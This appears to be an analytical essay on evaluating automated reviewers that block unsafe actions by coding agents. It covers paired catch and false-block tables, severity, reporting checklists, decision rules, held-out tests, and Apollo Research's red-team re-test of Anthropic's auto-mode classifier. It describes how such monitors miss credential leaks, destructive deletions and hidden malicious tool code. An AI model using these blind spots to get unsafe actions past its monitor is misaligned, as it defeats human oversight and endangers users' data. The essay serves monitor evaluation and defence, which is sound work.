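To compare the two versions, we need a base rate. Anthropic doesn't publish one, so assume that one reviewed action in 1,000 is unsafe. Per 100,000 reviewed actions, the figures are then:

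| | Catches (of 100 unsafe) | False blocks (of 99,900 safe) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 93.4 | 8,492 |
| Both stages | 83.0 | 400 |
| Difference | 10.4 | 8,092 |

Using the filter alone would produce about 780 extra false blocks for each extra unsafe action caught. If missing an unsafe action is as bad as 220 false blocks, as in the estimate for the deleted branch, the second stage is worth having. But if one reviewed action in 200 were unsafe, the filter alone would produce only about 155 extra false blocks per extra catch, and it would be the better choice.

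That calculation treats every false block as equally harmful, which makes the filter look better than it is. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, a session would accumulate twenty false blocks after about 235 safe actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. Claude Code would then stop and ask for the user. For long sessions, I'd give this difference more weight than the ratio of 780, because an agent that keeps stopping defeats the purpose of auto mode.

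The ratio is also very uncertain. The false-block rates come from ordinary internal traffic and the miss rates from a separate collection of 52 dangerous actions. Nine misses out of 52 is 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The difference between the two versions depends on even fewer actions. The second stage can only release actions that the filter flagged, so the 10.4-point difference amounts to five or six dangerous actions that it released. (It isn't a whole number because 6.6% of 52 is 3.4. Anthropic doesn't explain this, but it may have averaged several runs.) With so few actions, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 22 points, which puts the ratio between about 370 and 1,700.

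The tradeoff also depends on the kind of unsafe action. On synthetic attempts to leak data, the filter alone missed 1.8% and the full pipeline missed 5.7%. If all unsafe actions were like these, the filter alone would make about 2,100 more false blocks than the full pipeline for each additional unsafe action it caught.

### Blocking more and judging better

A reviewer that blocks more actions will usually catch more unsafe ones, even if it is no better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones. The candidate blocks 234 actions and the incumbent 176, so some of the candidate's lead may come from being stricter.

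Random extra blocking can't explain the difference between the reviewers. To catch eight of the 24 unsafe actions it missed by blocking at random, the incumbent would have to block a third of the actions it now allows, including about 6,600 safe ones. A stricter incumbent, however, would block the most suspicious of the actions it now allows.

If the incumbent gives each action a risk score, as Codex's first reviewer did, the company can test this directly. It lowers the incumbent's cut-off, the score needed for a block, until the incumbent also makes 150 false blocks, and then compares catches. If the incumbent catches 83, the company could get nearly all of the candidate's advantage by changing the cut-off. If it catches only 77, the candidate is better at judging actions. The company should choose the cut-off on one part of the log and count catches on another, because a cut-off chosen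 and tested on the same actions will look better than it is.

Many reviewers return only a verdict. For these, the company can run the reviewer ten times on each action and use the number of blocks as a score. It can also vary the instructions. For example, the prompts for the two stages of Anthropic's classifier differ only in their final instruction.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a test that distinguishes a guard model's ability to recognise danger from its tendency to block. In each of 102 dangerous tasks, a user asks the agent to run a project's own tool, and hidden code in the tool deletes or overwrites a file that it should leave alone. Each task is paired with a safe version that has the same request and command but harmless code. A guard model called TS-Guard blocked 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe versions, so its blocks were no evidence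 of danger. Another, Qwen3Guard, blocked nothing, so its false-block rate was zero but it missed every harmful command.

Wu and colleagues' own reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it received only the conversation and the command. When they first ran each command in a sandbox and gave the reviewer a report of what had changed, it blocked 1.0% of the twins and 84.3% of the harmful commands.

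They also tried having the model predict the command's effects instead of observing them. With prediction, 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with observed effects, but the model again blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Prediction avoided four more harmful outcomes and blocked 62 more safe tasks, which is a poor trade even on a test where half the tasks are dangerous.

### Using both reviewers

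The company doesn't have to choose one reviewer. Because it has both verdicts on every action, it can work out from the paired tables what the two would do together:

| Rule | Catches | False blocks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Block only if both reviewers block | 70 | 40 |
| Incumbent alone | 76 | 100 |
| Candidate alone | 84 | 150 |
| Block if either reviewer blocks | 90 | 210 |

The best rule depends on *k*. Using the candidate alone, instead of requiring both reviewers to block, catches 14 more unsafe actions but adds 110 false blocks, or about 7.9 per extra catch. Blocking when either reviewer blocks catches another 6 but adds another 60 false blocks, or 10 per extra catch. So the company should require both reviewers to block if *k* is between about 0.6 and 7.9, use the candidate alone if it is between 7.9 and 10, and block on either verdict if it is above 10.

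The incumbent alone is never the best option. When *k* is low enough for the incumbent to beat the candidate, blocking an action only if both reviewers would block it is better still. The break-even of 6.25 therefore applies only to a company that will run just one of the reviewers.

Running two reviewers takes extra time and money, and how much depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. If both must block an action to stop it, the second reviewer needs to judge only what the first one flagged, which is 176 actions if the incumbent goes first. Anthropic's two stages work this way. If either can block an action alone, the second reviewer has to judge everything the first one allowed, which is 19,824 actions in the same order. This can add a noticeable delay to every routine command, and it may not be feasible if the second reviewer is a person.

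### Severity

So far every miss has had the same cost, which is clearly wrong. Suppose the company sorts the 20 unsafe actions on which the reviewers disagree by the harm they would do:

| Harm if allowed | Candidate-only catches | Incumbent-only catches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deletion that someone can restore from a backup | 9 | 1 |
| Permanent loss of a developer's work | 4 | 2 |
| Leaked credentials or customer data | 1 | 3 |
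| Total | 14 | 6 |

The candidate catches more overall, but it would let through three leaks that the incumbent stops, and stop only one that the incumbent misses. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the candidate's catches score 149 and the incumbent's score 321. With weights of 1, 2 and 5, the candidate leads by 22 to 20. The result depends on the weights, and the most important row contains only four actions, so it's better to publish this table and let people read those four cases than to publish only a weighted total.

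Severity scores shouldn't be used as weights. On Anthropic's scale, deleting rows from a production database scores 7 and leaking all of a company's source code scores 10. Ten such leaks therefore total 100 and fifteen such deletions total 105, but few companies would accept the leaks to prevent the deletions. Anthropic avoids this problem by reporting how many sessions reach each severity level or higher, which doesn't require readers to treat the scores as amounts. Whoever assigns severity should do it without seeing the verdicts, for the same reasons that apply to safety labels.

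When a miss would be worse, the threshold for blocking should be lower, and some extra false blocks are acceptable. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode gets stricter when the stakes are higher. When their requests involved production systems or other high-impact targets, it blocked 19 of 75 unsafe actions, compared with 8 of 67 for low-impact targets. But it also blocked 16 of 46 safe actions, compared with 6 of 65 for low-impact targets. Its catch rate therefore rose by only 13 points, while its false-block rate rose by 26 points.

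False blocks differ in severity too. Blocking a test run wastes a minute, but blocking the command that would undo a faulty release while customers can't log in could do more harm than many of the missed unsafe actions.

### One score or two limits

A company can combine misses and false blocks into one weighted score, such as net benefit, or set a separate limit on each. For example, it might require that the catch rate fall by no more than the non-inferiority margin and that the new reviewer block no more than 1% of safe actions.

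The best argument for a score is that the company has to state how many false blocks it would accept to catch one unsafe action. Choosing either reviewer implies such a number anyway, and people can dispute it more easily when it is stated. A score also adjusts when the base rate of unsafe actions changes. If unsafe actions became ten times rarer, the case for the stricter reviewer would be much weaker, but the two limits above would stay the same.

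But two reviewers can have the same score and fail in different ways. At *k* = 6.25, the incumbent and the candidate both score 60, although one misses 24 unsafe actions and the other misses 16. *Beyond accuracy* gives a medical example in which two tests have the same Youden's index (the catch rate minus the false-positive rate). Most of one test's errors are false alarms. The other's errors are split about evenly between false alarms and missed cases when 20% of people have the disease, and include a larger share of missed cases when 30% do.

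A score also allows a large benefit to one group to offset a loss to another. *Interpreting diagnostic accuracy studies for patient care* notes that those who fund healthcare may weigh the two errors differently from patients and clinicians. With coding agents, a false block mostly affects the developer, while a leak may hurt customers who had no say in the choice of reviewer. A limit on misses protects those customers no matter how much time the developers would save.

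Limits don't take into account how far above or below them a reviewer falls. Under a 1% limit on false blocks, a reviewer that catches 99% of unsafe actions but blocks 1.01% of safe ones would fail, while one that blocks 0.99% and catches barely more than the existing reviewer would pass. Whoever chose 1% also judged how many false blocks are worth accepting to catch one unsafe action, but the limit doesn't show what that judgement was.

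I think limits suit the harms that a company wouldn't accept in exchange for any realistic reduction in false blocks, and a score suits the rest. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the reviewer's own rules, which never permit sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request, but let the user's consent outweigh the risk for most other actions. A company could likewise reject any candidate that misses credential leaks the existing reviewer catches, and compare the remaining candidates by net benefit.

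Scoring the reviewers doesn't require agreement on an exact *k*. *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening*, a review of ways to screen for an eye disease, repeats its analysis with a missed case counting 10 and then 20 times as much as a false alarm. The candidate beats the incumbent at both ratios, so a security team that favours 20 and a development team that favours 10 need to agree on a ratio only if they are also considering running both reviewers.

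## Reporting the disagreements and deciding before rollout

The person who approves the switch usually won't have read any of the recorded actions. The analyst's report should let that person check the conclusion, and let somebody else repeat the comparison when the next version comes out. A compact report on the invented example could look like this (the versions and dates are invented too):

| Item | Entry |
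|---|---|
| Reviewers | Incumbent: model A of 3 March 2026, instructions version 12. Candidate: model B of 12 May 2026, instructions version 3. Each received its usual input, and neither timed out. |
| Actions | All 20,000 recorded actions that went to review from 1 to 30 June 2026 |
| Labels | Two labellers and an adjudicator, none of whom saw a verdict. Both labellers called 75 actions unsafe, one of the two called another 50 unsafe, and kappa was 0.75. |
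| Unsafe actions (100) | Both block 70, candidate only 14, incumbent only 6, neither 10 |
| Safe actions (19,900) | Both block 40, candidate only 110, incumbent only 60, neither 19,690 |
| Differences, with 95% intervals | Catch rate: +8 points (−0.6 to 16.6). False-block rate: +0.25 points (0.12 to 0.38). |
| Catches by severity, candidate only against incumbent only | Restorable deletions 9 to 1, permanent loss of work 4 to 2, leaks 1 to 3 |
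| False blocks by type, candidate only against incumbent only | Deletions 65 to 20, uploads and pushes 15 to 10, other 30 to 30 |
| Unclear labels | None after adjudication. Eight changed labels would produce a tie in catches. |
| Exclusions | 12 further actions, because the recorder saved no transcript. Excluded for both reviewers. |

A report should identify a reviewer by its version, model and settings as well as its product name. For the Trajectory Labs test, Anthropic gives the version numbers of both products and each model's reasoning effort, which was "max" for GPT-5.6 Sol and "high" for the Claude models. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review ran GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort. A company that repeats one of these tests and gets a different result can at least check whether it used the same settings.

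The dates show whether the test was fair. In the specimen, the candidate's instructions are from May and the actions are from June, so nobody could have written the instructions to fit the actions.

A test's exclusions can matter as much as its results. The Trajectory Labs test used a browser connection the testers had built, so, as Anthropic points out, it didn't cover the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. A reader who missed this could mistake the results for an evaluation of the complete products.

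Labels that are still unclear need their own row in the table. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the same advice for unclear scans, since excluding them can leave only the extreme cases. If the adjudicator had been unable to decide on five of the 14 candidate-only catches, the analyst would report nine definite catches against six, with five unclear, so the candidate's lead would be between three and eight.

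### Reporting standards

Medicine has had a checklist for such reports since 2003. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items for studies of diagnostic tests. Researchers should report, for example, whether the people making the final diagnosis knew the test result, how severe the patients' disease was, and how many patients fell into each cell of the table. They should also state their hypotheses, because results are easier to interpret too favorably when a study has no specific hypothesis.

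Reporting checklists have helped only a little. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations showing that studies reported only 1.4 more items on average after the 2003 version of the STARD checklist appeared. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 diagnostic studies from 2015 and 2019, and fewer than 20% of them included the table of test results against diagnoses, which readers need to recalculate any of the results.

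*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD to AI by adding or modifying 18 items. Researchers should now report who labelled the data and how experienced they were, how the developers trained and tested the system, and whether the disease is distributed in the data as it would be among the intended patients. For a company comparing reviewers, that last item covers the base rate. Researchers should also report whether the system's outputs are stored for auditing. One completed copy, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, leaves that item, the sample size and the error analysis blank, so filling in the form doesn't guarantee a full report.

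Both checklists mainly address the accuracy of a single test, and a company could follow them for each reviewer separately without publishing the paired table. The company would report 84 catches and 16 misses for the candidate, and 76 catches and 24 misses for the incumbent. Those totals are consistent with 14 candidate-only catches and 6 incumbent-only catches, but also with 8 and 0, or 24 and 16.

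*QUADAS-C* (Yang, Mallett and colleagues, 2021) is a tool for judging whether a comparison of tests is biased, used alongside an older tool for single tests. Its questions include whether every patient had both tests, whether the people reading one test knew the result of the other, whether the conditions favoured either test, and whether the reference diagnosis used either test's result. Another is whether similar numbers of results are missing for each test, and for similar reasons. All of these apply to reviewers with little change. But none of the questions is about the statistics, so a company could count nine deletions from one session as nine separate catches and still get a good rating. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions rest mainly on expert consensus and theory, with little direct evidence of how much bias each problem causes.

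Official guidance on AI evaluation is newer and less specific. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. An international network of government AI institutes built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends scoring every system's outputs by the same criteria, checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample, and documenting each change evaluators make to a test. It is more flexible about inputs, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Comparing two reviewers involves a similar choice between giving both identical input and giving each its usual input.

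However, the network's guidance doesn't cover evaluations of agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, which are most of what a company choosing a reviewer must handle. For now, the best template is probably STARD's items plus the questions in QUADAS-C.

### Reading the lost catches

The paired table shows that the company would lose six catches by switching, but not what they have in common. Someone should therefore read all six and describe each one in the report:

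| Action that only the incumbent blocks | Harm if allowed | Blocks in ten reruns, incumbent / candidate | Likely cause |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Upload of logs containing a live access token | Leak | 10 / 0 | Missing context: the storage bucket was public |
| Push of a folder containing customer records | Leak | 10 / 0 | Missing context: the repository was public |
| Sharing link to a customer list | Leak | 9 / 1 | Missing context: anyone could open the link |
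| Deletion of a server branch with unfinished work | Permanent loss | 10 / 2 | Misread authorisation: "clean up old branches" |
| Reset that discards a day of uncommitted work | Permanent loss | 10 / 0 | Policy difference: the candidate's instructions permit resets |
| Deletion of backed-up test data without the required approval | Restorable | 6 / 5 | Chance variation |

The three leaks seem to share a cause. Each time, the candidate had no information showing that outsiders could reach the destination. Adding that information might let it catch all three, but until then it will probably allow the next such upload too. If the six losses had nothing in common, each would need its own fix, and the company would have to decide whether to accept about six such losses in every 20,000 actions.

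A model's stated reason for allowing an action may suggest a cause, but changing one thing and replaying the action is better evidence. To test for missing context, the analyst adds the missing fact. If the candidate blocks the upload once it is told that the bucket is public, the diagnosis was right. To test for misread authorisation, the analyst changes the request. If the candidate blocks the branch deletion after "clean up old branches" becomes "clean up my local branches", it can recognise an unauthorised deletion but read the original request too broadly.

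A policy difference is harder to find by replay, because the candidate may be following its instructions perfectly. The analyst has to compare those instructions with the labelling criteria. If they conflict, the company should decide which rule it wants and rewrite the other. Trębacz and colleagues describe such a difference when they explain that Auto-review allowed some harmful actions because they weren't serious enough to block.

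Label errors and chance variation are worth checking first, because neither calls for a change to the candidate. In this example, the blind recheck of all 190 disagreements found no label errors among the six. Ten reruns show which results were due to chance. The last action in the table isn't really a loss, since the two reviewers block it about equally often.

Some of the candidate's apparent losses arise because it blocks later than the incumbent. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research's report on its own tests for Anthropic, notes that a reviewer can block a risky change either when the agent makes it or later, when the agent runs or publishes it. Suppose the incumbent blocks the agent from writing a dangerous script, while the candidate would allow the script but block the command that runs it. The log ends at the incumbent's block, so it doesn't include that command, and the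 candidate gets no credit for blocking it. The company can check whether the candidate would block the command by restoring the saved environment and letting the agent continue.

Apollo Research also warns that a reviewer given more context is slower and more expensive, may do worse with long inputs, and is more exposed to hostile instructions hidden in them. When context is missing, it is therefore better to add one line stating whether a repository is public than to add the full output of every earlier command.

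The candidate-only catches deserve the same treatment, although people will be less eager to question them. If most of the 14 were chance results, the case for switching would be weaker. Each written description should point to the exact place in the transcript that supports it. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) uses this format for reviews of coding agents, giving each point a severity and a link to the step where the problem occurred, so a developer can check it in seconds.

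### A decision rule

If the company looks at these results before deciding what would be acceptable, it can justify almost any decision. Someone who wanted the candidate could argue that three leaks are too few to matter, and someone who didn't could propose a limit of 0.7% on false blocks, just below the candidate's 0.75%. So the company should write the rule down before the replay, along with what will happen if the candidate fails each part. Here is one such rule, applied to the example:

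| Condition | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate loses no more than 10% of the incumbent's catches | 6 of 76, or 7.9% | Yes |
| The 95% interval for the difference in catch rate stays above −5 points | −0.6 to 16.6 points | Yes |
| The candidate blocks no more than 1% of safe actions | 150 of 19,900, or 0.75% | Yes |
| The candidate loses no catch that prevented a leak of credentials or customer data | 3 lost | No |

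The rule has two limits on catches because a candidate can offset many lost catches with new ones. If the candidate alone caught 24 actions and the incumbent alone caught 16, the candidate would still be eight ahead, but it would have missed 21% of the actions the incumbent caught.

The candidate can't replace the incumbent because it missed three leaks that the incumbent caught. Missing even one would have ruled it out, which may seem too strict for a reviewer that catches more unsafe actions overall.

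The problem with a single-loss condition is that the same candidate becomes more likely to fail as the company collects more evidence. Suppose a candidate would let through 2% of the leaks that the incumbent stops. If the log contained ten such leaks, the candidate would have an 18% chance of losing at least one. With 100 leaks, the chance would be 87%. The condition also ignores any leaks that only the candidate catches.

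A no-loss rule still makes sense for harms that the company can't undo, because if the candidate fails it, the company can keep the incumbent for the actions that risk those harms and use the candidate for the rest. The company should also decide in advance how many reruns have to show a loss before it counts, or one unlucky verdict could stop the replacement.

### What to do with the result

Rejecting the candidate is right if it fails badly and has no obvious repair. Here, the three leaks probably share a cause, so revising the candidate looks more promising. The developers would add information about who can access an upload's destination, and the company would then test the new version on fresh actions.

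Using both reviewers would stop all three leaks immediately. If either could block any action, they would catch 90 unsafe actions but also block 210 safe ones (1.06%), which exceeds the limit. If the candidate reviewed everything and the incumbent also reviewed uploads and pushes, they would catch 87 unsafe actions and block 160 safe ones (0.80%), which meets all four conditions. The company chose this second arrangement after seeing the results, so it should confirm that the arrangement also meets the conditions on new actions.

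The company can also run the candidate live without authority, so that it judges real actions as they happen but only the incumbent's verdicts count. Or it can release the candidate to a limited group, where its verdicts do take effect. These two trials answer different questions:

| Unknown | Live without authority | Limited release |
|---|---|---|
| Do current actions resemble June's? | Yes | Only for that group |
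| How slow is the candidate, and how often does it fail, under real load? | Yes | Yes |
| What does the agent do after the candidate blocks it? | No | Yes |
| Do users override the candidate or switch it off? | No | Yes |
| Does the candidate miss rare, serious harms? | Only with labels and a long trial | Probably not |

A live trial in which the candidate can't block anything is a safe way to check the replay results. In the June log, the candidate blocks 234 of 20,000 actions, or 1.2%. If it would have blocked 3% of the actions in the live trial, either the work has changed or the replay was faulty. The trial also lets labellers ask users what they meant by a request while they still remember, and before anyone knows the outcome.

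Only a limited release shows whether people will tolerate the candidate. Trębacz and colleagues monitor how often Codex asks for permission, how often Auto-review approves or rejects, how much delay it adds, how often users override it and which commands it flags most. These numbers measure friction, but they aren't evidence that the verdicts are correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, have included a denial since mid-May. It takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure would be the same if every denial were a false block.

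A limited release is also a poor way to look for lost catches. The candidate missed three leaks that the incumbent caught in 20,000 actions, so a trial of 2,000 actions would have a 74% chance of showing none, and any that did occur would be real leaks. The company can reduce this risk by having the incumbent keep reviewing the group's actions without the power to block them, and sending an alert whenever it would have blocked an action the candidate allowed.

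The choice of group matters if the company wants to compare results. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. It left the mode optional at first for enterprise customers and for people using Claude through cloud providers, so that administrators had time to review the change. That is a sensible way to introduce a product, but it doesn't assign people to the groups at random. As with the flagged sessions, a difference in incidents between the two groups therefore wouldn't measure the reviewer's effect.

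### Why a test set wears out

A revised candidate can't get a fair second test on the June log, because its developers have read the 16 unsafe actions the earlier version missed and could write a rule for each one. The new version might then catch all 100 unsafe actions from June but only 85% of those in July.

This can happen even if the developers never look at a single action. Suppose they write ten versions of the instructions that are all equally good, each blocking any given unsafe action with a probability of 80%. On 100 unsafe actions, the scores would vary by about four points through luck alone, and the best of the ten would score about 86% on average. The developers would naturally choose that version, and its catch rate in use would be 80%. (The effect is smaller if the versions mostly miss the same actions.)

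The simplest solution is to test each new version on actions recorded after it was finished. If there are too few of these actions, the company can set aside part of the log before development starts. It should split the log by user, or at least by session, because otherwise near-identical actions will end up in both parts. The developers should see only total scores on the held-out part, and the report should state how many versions the company has tested on it.

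Actions that have already been used are still useful for checking that old problems haven't returned. Podivilov and colleagues run a small set of coding scenarios every night to catch new faults in their own agent. A reviewer's past misses can serve the same purpose, as long as nobody presents the result as a catch rate.

Letting an outside organisation hold the test set is safer still. In August 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, as Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. The programme has started with image analysis, so it can't yet be used to compare reviewers of agent actions.

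### Apollo's re-test of auto mode

Apollo Research played this role for auto mode in its two-week pilot with Anthropic, when it re-tested the hardened classifier on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the shared ones, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

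The two percentages sound wildly unequal, but they are shares of very different totals. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks (Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure), then 1,000 such attacks would come out roughly like this:

| Held-out attacks | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version caught | 862 | 18 | 880 |
| Old version missed | 60 | 60 | 120 |
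| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

There would be 60 gains and 18 losses, or a little over three gains per loss, and the miss rate would fall from 12% to 7.8%. The miss rate would also be 7.8% for a version with 42 gains and no losses, or for one that caught all 120 of the old misses but let through 78 attacks that the old version had stopped. Few companies would treat these three upgrades alike, especially if the losses were all of one kind. Anthropic doesn't report what the lost attacks had in common.

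The net effect also depends on the share of attacks the old version missed. If it had missed only 3.8%, the gains and losses would have cancelled out at the same two percentages, because half of its misses would equal 2% of its catches.

The held-out result is the more convincing evidence. Anthropic never had access to those attacks, so it couldn't have written rules for them, and it reasonably concludes that the improvement extends beyond the attacks it had studied. The fall from 12% to 7% also includes the attacks that Apollo had shared, so some of it may come from fixes for those specific cases. Anthropic acknowledges that neither set of attacks can show the miss rate in ordinary use, and describes the attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

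Some of the gains and losses could also be due to chance variation between runs. Anthropic doesn't mention running the old version twice to check for this, or state how many attacks were in either set.

Apollo expects to repeat such campaigns when developers release new versions of their reviewers. Each round will need new attacks if Apollo shares the successful ones from the previous round. Including ordinary actions would also help, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the hardened version blocks harmless work more often than the old one did.
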